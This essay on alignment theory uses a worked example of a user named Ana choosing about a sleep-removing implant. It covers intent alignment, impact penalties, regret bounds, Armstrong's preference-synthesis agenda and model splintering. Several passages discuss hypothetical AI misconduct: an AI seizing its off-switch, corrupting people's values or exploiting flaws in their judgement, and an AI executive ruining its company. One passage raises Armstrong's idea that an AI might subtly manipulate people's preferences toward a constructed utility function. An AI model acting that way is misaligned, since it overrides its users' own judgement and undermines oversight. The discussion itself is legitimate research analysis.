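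Take three assistants that all maximise Ana's true reward in this sense. Each starts with a probability of 90 percent on one of her three candidate utility functions and 5 percent on each of the others. Watching her choose between her present routine and the shorter week never changes these probabilities, since the three functions agree there. Their expected values are:

| Function the assistant favours | B: shorter week | C: implant | D: letters | Choice |
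|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 6 | 31.15 | 11.25 | C |
| u2 | 6 | -87.85 | 8.7 | D |
| u3 | 6 | -0.3 | 1.05 | B |

Each assistant can truthfully claim to be trying to do what Ana wants. If she has settled views about the implant and the letters, at least two of the three have misjudged her, and a conversation could correct them. If she has no views, none of them has misjudged her, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one assistant to another.

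Dai asked for something more formal and suggested calling an AI X percent aligned if it would achieve X percent of the greatest possible value when run with unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that unlimited computing power would remove the errors caused by imperfect models of people, and those errors matter a great deal in practice. For the limiting case, he would also give the AI perfect information about the operator and require it to make the best decisions according to her "preferences", a word he used as a placeholder for a concept nobody had yet defined. An assistant with perfect information about Ana would have nothing left to learn about her, so if her utility function has a gap, the whole difficulty would be in defining "preferences".

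### What "want" could mean

Christiano uses "want" for an idealisation that is hard to define, rather than for whatever a person would say they want at the moment. He argues that the everyday meaning of "want" already involves at least mild idealisation. If someone is trying to help you get what you want but fails to mention a consideration that would totally change your mind, we would normally say that they had made a mistake.

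This fills some of Ana's gaps. Suppose she would refuse the implant as soon as she heard about its complications, whoever told her and in whatever order. An assistant that books the operation without mentioning them is not doing what she wants in Christiano's sense, even though she had formed no view. But mild idealisation doesn't help if she would accept after talking to a friend who has the implant and refuse after talking to a surgeon, since both conversations could be honest and complete.

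Christiano also considered letting "what H wants" be vague, so that several preferences could qualify. A would then be aligned with H if everything A is trying to do is what H wants in this looser sense. He was not satisfied with this version either. If u1, u2 and u3 all qualify for Ana, the assistant that books the implant counts as aligned, even though the implant is worth −100 on another preference that is equally hers. We could instead require an action to be best under every qualifying preference, but the three functions have different best options, so no action would pass.

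In a 2015 essay, Christiano suggested avoiding some of these questions. He doubted that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many cases where people are unsure and answer inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. He saw a further difficulty in radically unfamiliar domains, which raise questions such as which kinds of creature to care about. But people do have robust instrumental goals, including staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding better what they want. Ana, for example, may have no opinion about life without sleep but still firmly want to be able to switch her assistant off. An AI could pursue such goals with all its ingenuity without settling any case where people's intuitions conflict.

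Dai was sceptical that instrumental goals would carry over so easily, because he doubted that an AI could tell what different resources are worth in a novel situation without at least a rough idea of what they are for. Shah had said that an AI that is unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open. Dai thought that this looks simple only if we already know the person's ultimate goals, just as a large multiplication table is a long list of unrelated facts to anyone who doesn't understand multiplication. The implant would give Ana several more hours a day to use as she likes but might take away her ability to sleep, so it isn't obvious which choice keeps more options open. Shah accepted that the AI would need some idea of people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die, but didn't think it would need a function it could maximise.

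### People as judges of unfamiliar outcomes

Christiano's mild idealisation still relies on the user's judgement once she has heard the relevant facts. Dai compares a human to a badly designed AI that nobody understands, that is full of security holes, and that doesn't know its ultimate values. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. He argues that asking it about arbitrary actions would clearly be unsafe for a much more powerful AI to do. The AI would have to find smaller questions that the person can handle safely, and infer from her answers what she would say about the real choice if she could safely consider it. If it did this badly, it could draw the wrong conclusion or corrupt her values.

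A well-meaning AI could do similar damage in other ways. It could give people so much power, or such novel choices, that their moral development can't keep up. It could sincerely offer them arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Even when it only looks for ways to improve someone's life, it may in effect search for inputs on which their judgement fails, much as an optimiser finds responses that a reward model overrates.

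People's deliberation may also be safe only because they lack the means to carry out some of their wishes. In another of Dai's examples, someone wants to make himself 100 percent certain that God exists before he thinks any further. He has no way to do it, so he keeps thinking and eventually realises that such certainty would be a bad idea. An AI that granted his original wish would have prevented him from reaching that conclusion.

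Shah's answer is to gradually widen what the AI does, so that people have time to work out what they want. They would answer its questions cautiously and deliberate a lot before approving anything that seemed to have a large effect. Ana's assistant might begin by drafting letters that she rewrites, and she would learn what she thinks about option D from cases close to her present life. The implant is harder because there may be no small version of it to try first. Shah admitted that he didn't know how to deal with events unlike anything in the past.

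They also disagreed about the size of the danger, though neither had much data. Dai thought well-motivated AI corrupting people's values was as great a risk to humanity as badly motivated AI, and that each risk was above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived within about 20 years. Christiano agreed the problem was real but guessed that work on it would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on motives.

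### Measuring impact without knowing the values

Shah had also suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understands our values. Dai asked how anyone could define "high-impact" or "irreversible" before there is a utility function. We can never undo all the consequences of an action, so when we call it reversible, we mean that we can undo its effect on what we care about. If the AI is only slightly unsure of the utility function, it can avoid everything that any likely candidate treats as an irreversible loss. But if it has very little idea, almost any action could cause such a loss. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, whose overriding concern is to reduce suffering. Perhaps she should spend all her resources on preventing the technological progress that leads to space colonisation, in which case spending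 them on anything else does irreversible harm.

Ana's case has the same structure. If u1 is correct, she permanently loses 34 units for every week she spends on the shorter schedule without the implant, so waiting looks harmless only if we have already disregarded u1.

Shah replied that he meant something less exact, closer to continuing the status quo and not doing things that would seem crazy to a human. Most employees have a sense of what they may do on their own initiative and what needs their manager's approval, even though neither is defined for them.

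Alex Turner, who developed a method called attainable utility preservation, thought that a formal answer was possible too. The method uses a set of auxiliary utility functions, which need have nothing to do with the user's values. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most that the agent could expect to achieve on the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a. The agent then pays a penalty equal to the average over i of

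|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|.

A drastic action tends to change how well the agent could pursue almost any goal, so the choice of goals may not matter much. Turner reported that, in experiments he had not yet published, the penalty led to the desired behaviour even when the auxiliary functions were random or very simple. He accepted that some complex human values would suffer, but he expected the losses to be mostly negligible because they would come from the status quo continuing or from objectively mild actions, which are usually mild by human standards too.

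The penalty needs no value for the implant, so it works the same way whether Ana's view is unknown or doesn't exist. It would probably discourage the operation, which would be hard to undo and would greatly change what the assistant could do with her week. The penalty for the letters might be very small. Under u3, the letters are Ana's worst option, but they leave her only 6 units worse off than the shorter week, while the implant leaves her 106 units worse off under u2. These numbers are invented, and they happen to fit Turner's penalty. Someone who cared more about her friendships could lose far more from the letters, even if they barely changed what the assistant could achieve. Because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, it also gives Ana's present routine a special status that she may never have chosen to give it.

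### Subjective regret bounds

Kosoy thinks good motives are not enough, because an innocent mistake can be catastrophic. In one of her examples, an AI called Alpha believes it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence. The user in that simulated world would approve some irreversible action, so Alpha takes it and causes real harm. Shah thought this unlikely and argued that if Alpha could predict the real user's refusal, it would not be corrigible. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict it.

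She proposes to prove a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best available option. In its simplest form, subjective regret measures that shortfall from the user's own point of view. If V(π) is the expected value of the agent following policy π, calculated from the user's preferences and her beliefs about the world, then

subjective regret of π = max V(π′) − V(π),

where the maximum is over all the policies π′ that the agent could follow. Kosoy's plan is to specify how the AI and the user will interact, state some assumptions about reality, and prove that the regret stays reasonably small if they hold. Nobody then has to decide whether the agent was trying.

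For Ana, the implant has a regret of 109 units if u2 is correct. If u1 is correct, the letters have a regret of 28, the shorter week 34 and her present routine 35. So no option keeps her regret below 28 under all three functions. If we could assume that u1 is false, the shorter week would have a regret of at most 3.

Kosoy had said that intent alignment works if the AI has the right prior, but that success then depends entirely on the assumptions about the prior. Shah objected that the same is true of Kosoy's own bounds, because her prior has to guarantee that some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user only fairly ordinary questions. Kosoy agreed that a bound cannot show whether its assumptions are realistic, which we have to judge with help from fields such as physics and cognitive science. Its purpose is to show that the assumptions would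 be sufficient and to guide the search for better ones.

Shah still thought that an easier, less reliable method could be the better choice. In his analogy, someone has to say whether 21 coin flips will produce more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip 1 percent of the time. The other is perfect, but there is a 50 percent chance that it won't be finished in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time. Someone who relies on the second, and guesses if it isn't ready, will be right 75 percent of the time. The analogy assumes that errors are small and independent. If Dai is right about people's judgement, errors outside the domain could be large and all be in the same direction.

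In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes is sceptical of indirect arguments that a bound ensures corrigibility. The argument here is that an AI that seized control of its off-switch would score poorly on its objective, so a proof that it scores well also proves that it will not do this. This argument also fails if the objective has no reliable value for that outcome.

Kosoy continued this line of work in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which describes Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical protocol she designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. She has also analysed regret in simple repeated choices for agents whose models use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. The UK's AI Security Institute also takes learning theory seriously as a route to alignment. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists a shift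 in the distribution of inputs as one reason a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere.

None of this requires the user's answers to be consistent. Kosoy expects that people will often answer ordinary questions differently if asked in a different order. If this leaves several equally plausible interpretations of a user's beliefs, she thinks learning any one of them should be good enough. That is reasonable if the interpretations recommend similar actions. But if Ana's answers fit both u1 and u2, the choice between them would decide whether she has the operation. Kosoy also notes that an AI may become certain how a user would answer a question but, in the worst case, can never be certain that no further argument would change her answer.

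A regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately, so Kosoy adds a second condition, on a quantity she calls dangerousness. It compares two policies, given some event S that the AI could observe. One policy follows a safe baseline until S happens, and the other follows the AI's learning algorithm until then. After S, both do whatever is best according to the user. The algorithm's dangerousness is the expected utility of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or less, running the AI until S does no worse than not running it. Because the comparison includes what happens after S, it also counts the harm of destroying opportunities that a better AI could have used later.

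This condition can deal with some gaps. Let S be the day when Ana makes up her mind about the implant, and let the baseline be her present routine. Suppose an assistant acting on u1 books the operation before S, and nobody can reverse it. If she settles on u2, her utility is −100 a week with the implant and would have been 9 without it, so the assistant's dangerousness is 109 units for every week after S. If she settles on u1, the dangerousness is negative, because she has enjoyed the implant for longer. Her preferences before S don't affect the calculation for those later weeks. But living without sleep may affect which utility function she settles on. She might settle on u1 if she has the implant and on u2 if she doesn't, and then we would need some further reason to judge both policies by one function rather than the other.

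## Building one utility function from partial preferences

If Ana has no settled view of the implant, her assistant can't work out which extension of her utility function to use just by having more data or better motives. In his Research Agenda v0.9 (2019), Stuart Armstrong proposed constructing one. An AI would collect the many small preferences that a person holds at about one time and combine them into a single utility function over all outcomes. He doesn't think there is a true utility function to find, so he aims for an "adequate" one. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with him, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, but people have to give it the right assumptions.

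### Reading preferences off mental models

A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes within a mental model, usually between two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it.

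Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because behaviour alone cannot reveal them, even if we favour simple explanations. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. He calls his definition a normative assumption because we choose to count these comparisons as preferences, and no fact about the world forces us to.

At any moment, Ana is thinking about very few of her preferences. The AI could ask about the others, but Armstrong warns that questions can create new preferences. He therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. They can describe strange situations, as long as the description is too short to sway her. But some brief questions prompt a long chain of reasoning. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong imagines ten firefighters who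 could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 percent chance that all of them die. An answer combines several partial preferences, which he wants to separate.

The AI also has to work out what Ana's concepts refer to. Armstrong would look for variables in her mind that predict real things, such as how many hours she has free. In ordinary situations, the exact variable the AI picks matters little because related features tend to occur together, but in unfamiliar situations they can occur separately. "Natural" food, for example, has connotations of being healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and Armstrong suggests extending those connotations when "natural" itself stops making sense. He later turned to this problem of extending concepts and discussed it in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

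One-step hypotheticals deal fairly well with ignorance, but gaps in preferences are harder. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really difficult. His example was an elected leader who starts to act in authoritarian ways. People could treat this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, which they should put up with until the next election. The situation has features of both, and people have no partial preference about the combination because they have never considered it.

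### From many preferences to one function

The AI first groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group to all possible worlds. A fear of mugging might become a fear of pain, violence and theft in general. Each generalised preference ranks every world, but only by the features its group concerns. Armstrong accepts the risk in generalising because the alternative is a function that fits all of Ana's answers perfectly but is useless elsewhere.

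Next, the AI puts the generalised preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them together. Armstrong thinks contradictory preferences will often lead to a compromise. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for instance, could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. The weights work as exchange rates between preferences. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he asks the AI to find a formula for them that extends to all situations.

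The choice of scale can decide the outcome. In *Toy model piece #2*, Armstrong tries a normalisation that gives each function an average of 0 over all worlds and a maximum of 1. For Ana's four options, a function that encodes only a preference for the implant gives it 1 and the other options −1/3, while one that encodes only an objection to it gives it −3 and the others 1. The implant then totals −2 and every other option 2/3, so the objection wins even though both functions have the same weight. Armstrong defends this feature because an objection to one world rules out only that world, while a wish for one world rules out all the others.

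People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In the synthesis, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. *Moral as a preference label* describes a person who wants everything she regards as moral to count for more, whatever that turns out to include. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that the AI settles the highest level of preferences first and works down, and that each level can change the procedure for the next. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to live by a tidy moral system wouldn't have to outweigh someone's love for a particular person.

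Armstrong wants the process to end with a utility function mainly because a utility function is stable. He expects people to gain more control over their own minds, and pressure to be consistent will then push their preferences towards some utility function anyway. He would rather construct a good one than let preferences drift until they settle. Utility functions are also easy to move from one agent to another. He does not want to simplify Ana's preferences until they are in perfect harmony, since a person with no preferences at all would also have perfect harmony.

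### A preorder and the indifference rule

Armstrong worked out some of the mathematics in a series of toy models. In his first definition, a partial preference was a ranking of two worlds that differ only in the value of one variable, such as whether someone receives an ice cream or a kick in the groin. He explains in *Toy model piece #4* that this definition cannot express a preference for more people over fewer, because that preference ranks long series of worlds rather than pairs.

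His second definition used a preorder, a relation ≤ between worlds with two properties. Every world satisfies w ≤ w, and if w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃, then w₁ ≤ w₃. A preorder may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Let w(n, v) be a world where n people are smiling and v describes everything else. The preference for more smiling people is then

w(n, v) ≤ w(n′, v) whenever n ≤ n′.

Since v is the same on both sides, this compares only worlds that are otherwise identical. The worlds therefore form separate chains, one for each v. If a chain runs w₀ < w₁ < … < wₘ, Armstrong gives its members the utilities

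U(wₖ) = 2k − m.

The worlds in a chain of four get −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world the preference doesn't rank against any other gets 0. Every chain averages 0, so the formula treats whatever is missing from the mental model as irrelevant. We can call this the indifference rule.

Ana's data consist of her ranking of the shorter week (B) above her present routine (A). Suppose the AI takes her mental model to be "the more free time, the better". We can recover u1 exactly if one level of free time is 1.6 hours a week. Let the shorter week free 1.6 hours, the letters (D) 11.2 hours, and the implant (C) 56 hours, or eight hours a night. These options are then 1, 7 and 35 levels above her present routine. If all 36 levels are possible whatever the other features are, the formula gives:

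| Option | Level of free time | U = 2k − 35 | U/2 + 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | 0 | −35 | 5 |
| B: shorter week | 1 | −33 | 6 |
| C: implant | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| D: assistant writes to friends | 7 | −21 | 12 |

The last column is u1, so the assistant books the operation. Ana didn't think about her body when she compared A and B because it was the same under both. The rule treats this omission as evidence that she doesn't care about her body.

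The implant's value also depends on the assumption that all the levels are always possible. Suppose that only the first eight are possible without the implant, while all 36 are possible with it. Ana's present routine is now at the bottom of a chain of eight and gets −7, the shorter week gets −5, and the implant still gets 35. If we rescale so that A is 5 and B is 6 again, the implant is worth 26 instead of 40, even though nothing about Ana or the implant has changed.

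Armstrong noticed a related problem with population. A village, Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars differ so much in population that it makes no sense to vary the number of people while holding everything else fixed. His third definition uses a one-to-one map that takes a world to the same world with, for example, one person fewer. Applying the map repeatedly produces a chain of worlds. The definition determines how far apart two worlds in the same chain are, but not how to compare worlds in different chains.

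The same difficulty came up when a reader pointed out that adding nearly identical worlds can reverse a ranking. The best world in a chain of four gets 3, and the best in a chain of three gets 2. If we add two copies of the worst world to the second chain, each differing by the position of an atom and ranked slightly lower, that chain has five worlds and its best one gets 4. Armstrong replied that such tiny differences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. This requires the AI to know which differences Ana considers tiny.

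### The counterexample and the repair

Armstrong's first method for combining preferences was to normalise each one and add them, but he found a case where this goes wrong. In that case, a person has five partial preferences over the outcomes P, Q, R, S and T, each with weight 1: P over Q, Q over R, P over R, Q over S and Q over T. Each preference gives ½ to its preferred outcome, −½ to the other outcome in the pair and 0 to the rest.

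P wins two comparisons and gets a total of 1. Q wins three and loses one, so it also gets 1. But in the only direct comparison between them, the person prefers P. If she also preferred Q to a sixth outcome, Q would have the higher total. Q's total is high because Q appears in more comparisons, much as a sports team could top a league by playing extra matches against weak opponents.

The sum also makes the distance between P and R too large. The preferences for P over Q and for Q over R put P one unit above R. Adding the direct preference for P over R, which the other two already imply, raises the distance to two units. The direct preference has a weight of only 1, so if anything it should make the distance smaller than the total of 2 suggested by two separate steps of 1.

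In the repaired method, each partial preference specifies a distance between two outcomes. If preference i ranks H above G with weight wᵢ, it asks for U(H) − U(G) to equal wᵢ. The AI then chooses the function U that minimises

Σ wᵢ [wᵢ − (U(H) − U(G))]².

Armstrong calls this quantity energy. It is lowest when the distances between outcomes are, on the whole, close to the ones the preferences ask for. The formula here covers preferences with one comparison each, and for longer chains he takes an average over the comparisons. In the example, with Q fixed at 0, the results are:

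| Outcome | Normalised sum | Energy method |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2/3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| R | −1 | −2/3 |
| S | −½ | −1 |
| T | −½ | −1 |

P is now above Q. The distance from P to R is 4/3, a compromise between the direct comparison's 1 and the other two comparisons' total of 2. More preferences for Q over other outcomes would no longer push Q above P, since they would only determine the positions of those other outcomes.

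In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies this method to a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the correct bin to one in the wrong bin with weight 20, the correct bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12. These weights are inconsistent because the two smaller steps add up to 24, not 20. If the floor is worth 0, the correct bin a, and the wrong bin −a, the energy is 20(20 − 2a)² + 24(12 − a)², which is lowest at a = 10.46.

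The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other. It lowers the weights for cubes by 1 and raises the slightly smaller weights for eggs by 1. The second, with weight 2, is that only the bins should matter. It removes two preferences about a conveyor belt, which had weights of 2 and 1.

The preferences about the belt had produced some odd results before they disappeared. The robot disliked seeing an egg move along the belt and out of the room, but it had no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. No chain of comparisons linked the belt outcomes to the floor outcomes, so the method gave each group an average of 0. An egg at the start of the belt was worth 2, and an egg that left the room was worth −2. Armstrong thought the values should obviously run from 0 to −4.

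The energy method therefore fixes comparisons between linked outcomes but keeps the indifference rule for unlinked ones. If the AI recorded that Ana prefers B to A, but not that free time is the reason, neither the implant nor the letters would be linked to any other outcome. Both would get the average of 5 and 6, which is 5.5, and the assistant would choose the shorter week. Ana has the operation only if the AI stores her preference as a rule about free time rather than as a ranking of two outcomes. Armstrong's plan needs such rules because rankings alone can never recommend an unfamiliar option over the best familiar one.

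### Which further preferences would change Ana's result

Another reader's objection suggests that Ana's data lack a preference connecting separate groups of worlds. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and a good safety net when they live in extreme poverty. Neither preference compares the comfortable worlds with the desperate ones, so the method gives both groups the same average utility. Each partial preference is only a piece of the final function, and Armstrong replied that adding a third, for having one's needs met over living in poverty, would correct this.

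Ana also needs a preference that links altered bodies to unaltered ones. Asked a brief question, she might say that she would rather not have a permanent operation if the rest of her life stayed the same. On the scale of u1, this preference would have to lower the implant's utility by more than 28 units to rank it below the letters, and by more than 34 to rank it below the shorter week. A preference for writing to her friends herself would have to lower the letters' utility by more than 6 units to rank them below the shorter week. The assistant would choose the shorter week only if both preferences were strong enough to rank the other options below it.

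So Ana's answers have to establish both that she cares and how much. She might have some idea of how many free hours would make up for a minor operation, but the formula would have to extend this exchange rate to an operation that changes a third of her life. A meta-preference, such as a wish to put her health before her leisure, could help, but only if it concerned a preference the AI had already found, because meta-preferences work by changing weights.

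Armstrong would give less weight to partial preferences about extreme situations because people are unfamiliar with those situations and their concepts may break down there. This could hurt Ana. If she firmly says no to the implant, the AI will discount her answer because the implant is unfamiliar. But her preference for more free time comes from ordinary weeks, so it keeps its full weight even when the AI applies it to a week without sleep.

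His other safeguard looks more useful. He suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value of their own, and he told the Future of Life Institute that a large loss seems more likely than a large gain where our preferences are poorly defined. He objects to a transformed future only if our moral categories start breaking down in it. But a slight penalty would not outweigh the implant's lead of 28 units under u1. A larger one might, but then its size would decide Ana's case, and her partial preferences don't determine how large it should be.

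The sorting robot faces a small version of the same choice. When purple cubes and eggs arrive, it could ignore them, treat each as a partly red or partly blue object, or put them in two spare bins. All three policies give the same results for everything the robot has sorted so far. Armstrong says the best one depends on how machine learning extends the robot's concepts, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's meta-preferences. If no meta-preference applied, the designers would have to choose.

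### Whether the result is what the person cares about

Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation to the ideal synthesis would avoid most disasters. One such disaster would be an AI preventing all meaningful human contact because contact can be painful. We can easily see that people's partial preferences don't favour total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. One reader asked how the AI's intelligence could help if a separate procedure constructs the utility function first. Armstrong answered that the AI would be approximating the ideal procedure and could use its intelligence to do that well.

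Rohin Shah asked how we could be confident that the ideal procedure itself captures what we care about. Armstrong referred him to the rest of the agenda, especially its discussion of disasters, and said the question needed more research. One safeguard in that discussion is the use of general preferences such as "don't kill everyone", which would steer the synthesis away from bad combinations of narrower preferences. Another is to let people check the finished function against concerns that don't fit into the procedure. Both safeguards are strongest for outcomes that nearly everyone would recognise as terrible. The implant is a harder case because Ana herself doesn't know whether it would be a disaster.

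Wei Dai doubted the step from partial preferences to full ones. He values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could find out. People seem to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so he suggested that we first try to understand how they do it. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this but thought the problem belonged to the earlier stage, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. The problem is no easier at that stage, and the AI still has to solve it before it can apply Dai's preference to an unfamiliar mind.

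Other readers questioned whether the end product should be a utility function. One wanted a robot that lets people correct it, and had a test for whether a way of making decisions has this property. Expressing the test as a utility function over states of the world would require a translation at each end, and each could introduce errors. He accepted that some formal synthesis was needed, and that utility functions might be the only stable form for its result. Another reader imagined a program that would find approximate agents within a model of the world and return a utility function for each, with its range of validity. For Ana, such a program might return values for A and B and a warning about C and D, whereas Armstrong's method is designed to give numbers for C and D instead of a warning.

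*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable. If no number of free hours is better than, worse than or equal to an unaltered body, the weights in Armstrong's sum misrepresent Ana however carefully the AI measures them. He could reply that the assistant has to choose anyway, and that its choices will imply some exchange rate, but this would justify only using a rate, not attributing it to Ana.

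Dai and Armstrong also disagreed about what counts as adequate. Suppose the synthesis gives some value a weight of 5 percent. On Armstrong's view, there is no true weight to compare this with. He hopes that the many arbitrary choices in the procedure don't matter much because all of them lead to functions that avoid disaster.

Ana's case shows when the weights do matter. A mixture of 95 percent u1 and 5 percent u2 gives the implant 33 units, the letters 11.85 and the shorter week 6. The implant ranks first until the weight on u2 reaches about 20 percent, or about 24 percent with the normalisation from *Toy model piece #2*. A small weight can protect a value if the person can satisfy it a little at a time, for example by keeping one evening a week for friends. But Ana either has the implant or doesn't, so at 5 percent her concern for her body has no effect on the decision. To call the result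 adequate, we need some standard other than closeness to her true weights, and she may reasonably want to know who chose that standard.

The user may also reject the constructed utility function simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably answer "no!". He suggests involving them in the construction, and adds that if we are confident the function is safe, we might even want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A reader asked why we shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they might learn from their mistakes and would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation.

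The date of the synthesis also matters, because the function combines preferences from around one moment and could fix Ana's values before she has thought about life without sleep. In a discussion of Armstrong's *A theory of human values*, one commenter saw the appeal of waiting until people are wiser but thought that at some point they must hand control to a procedure chosen in advance. He wasn't sure Armstrong's procedure was far from the one they would eventually choose, though he thought many of its details were unsettled, including how to combine the preferences.

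## Extending concepts and values to new situations

Armstrong's synthesis works only if the AI can extend a person's concepts to situations she has never encountered. In 2020 he described this step as a separate problem, and he later co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on it. The task is to work out what a value that already works in familiar situations should become in unfamiliar ones.

### When features come apart

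Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that has learned this definition and arrests heart-transplant surgeons. The definition used to work because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Medical advances separated them, and people had to decide which features mattered. They now generally define death as brain death, and a technology that could rebuild brains would force them to revise the definition again.

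Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features or concepts of one world-model break down when someone moves to another. Value splintering is when a goal, preference or reward function stops being well defined because it relies on those concepts, and value extrapolation means extending it to the new world-model. Franklin and colleagues think that every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each one refers to a collection of correlated features. Ana's "free time" is an example, since her free hours have always come with a night's sleep and with letters she wrote herself.

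Most changes to an object don't affect whether a concept applies to it. A repainted car, for example, is clearly still a car. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong placed this case at one end of a continuum, with changes of ontology, where the basic categories of the world-model change, at the other. Even a drastic change can leave a concept with one clear successor, as energy had when relativity replaced Newtonian physics. Temperature, however, ended up with two successors: the physicist's quantity, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and how hot or cold something feels.

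### The formal set-up

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses, E is the set of environments in which it is valid, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law.

A refinement M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} covers at least the same environments as the original model and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy. A map q takes environments in E\*₀, a part of E\*, to their old descriptions in E, usually by forgetting the new features. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding the volume that a mole of the molecules occupies, so a litre of gas in the old model can be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen in the new one.

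Let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R\* on the new model with

R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E\*₀.

A natural refactoring of R extends R, in the sense already used for utility functions. The refinement splinters R if at least two natural refactorings disagree substantially somewhere in E\*.

Armstrong's example again uses red cubes and blue eggs. In this version the cubes are also smooth and stay dark at night, while the eggs are furry and glow. A person who notices only colour rewards an AI for each red object, but the AI observes all four features. One reward function that it could learn is

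cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red,

where each word stands for 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A red cube scores 1 and a blue egg scores 0, so this function fits all the training data although it penalises redness. It even works when the AI can see only an object's colour, since Q lets it infer the other features. But a red egg that is furry and glows scores −1, while the person's own rule would give it 1.

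Ana's utility function splinters in the same way. In her old model, the only feature that varies is free time, and the only environments are her present routine (A) and the shorter week (B). Adding her body and her letters as features adds two environments, the implant (C) and the letters the assistant writes to friends (D). The functions u1, u2 and u3 are three refactorings that agree only on A and B.

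Much depends on the word "natural", which Armstrong doesn't define formally. Without it, almost any change would count as splintering, since "count the red objects, except for this one" also fits the training data. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar objection, using the example of someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong accepted that splintering happens constantly in this sense, but he would ignore a sudden reversal unless there was some sign of it in the person's preferences or behaviour. That seems right for the blockchain, but it doesn't help to choose between u1 and u2, because someone who objects to having her body altered has not reversed any earlier preference.

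An AI can also miss splintering if it refines its model in small steps. Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a model whose only feature is free time, and applies "more free time is better" to every possible week in the one natural way. When it later adds her body to the model, the obvious refactoring is to keep counting free hours, so nothing looks ambiguous. The assistant finds the ambiguity only if it goes back to A and B and asks which functions on the full model fit both. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to compare each new model with the one from its training.

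One reader thought the term "splintering" covered too much. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will mislabel a white cat, even though its features haven't changed. He wanted to reserve the term for changes a system makes to its own model, because the two problems need different precautions. Designers can watch for unfamiliar inputs to prevent the first problem and restrict how the system updates its features to prevent the second. Armstrong was more interested in what an AI should do once either problem has occurred, and the reader agreed that the options are then much the same.

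### The AI chief executive

The AI that ruins its company by making semi-sentient teddy bears causes two kinds of splintering with one plan. It was trained on good and bad decisions by chief executives and the resulting changes in share price. In ordinary business, raising the share price also benefits the shareholders. The AI deliberately separates the two, because its plan includes a government ban that makes the shares worthless and the bears rare.

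The split between share price and benefit to shareholders is surprising, but not morally, because shareholders already have preferences about money, status and company. If the AI weighs the bears wrongly against the lost shares, it does so out of ignorance.

Whether it was right to make the bears is a different matter, because people's own concepts give conflicting answers. Rules about human tissue, pets and servants each fit the bears partly, and they conflict. Armstrong is uneasy about the brain tissue but could see himself deciding either way, and he would want to know whether the bears can suffer and what they prefer. The case probably involves both ignorance and a gap, since a clear finding that the bears suffer would settle the matter for many people.

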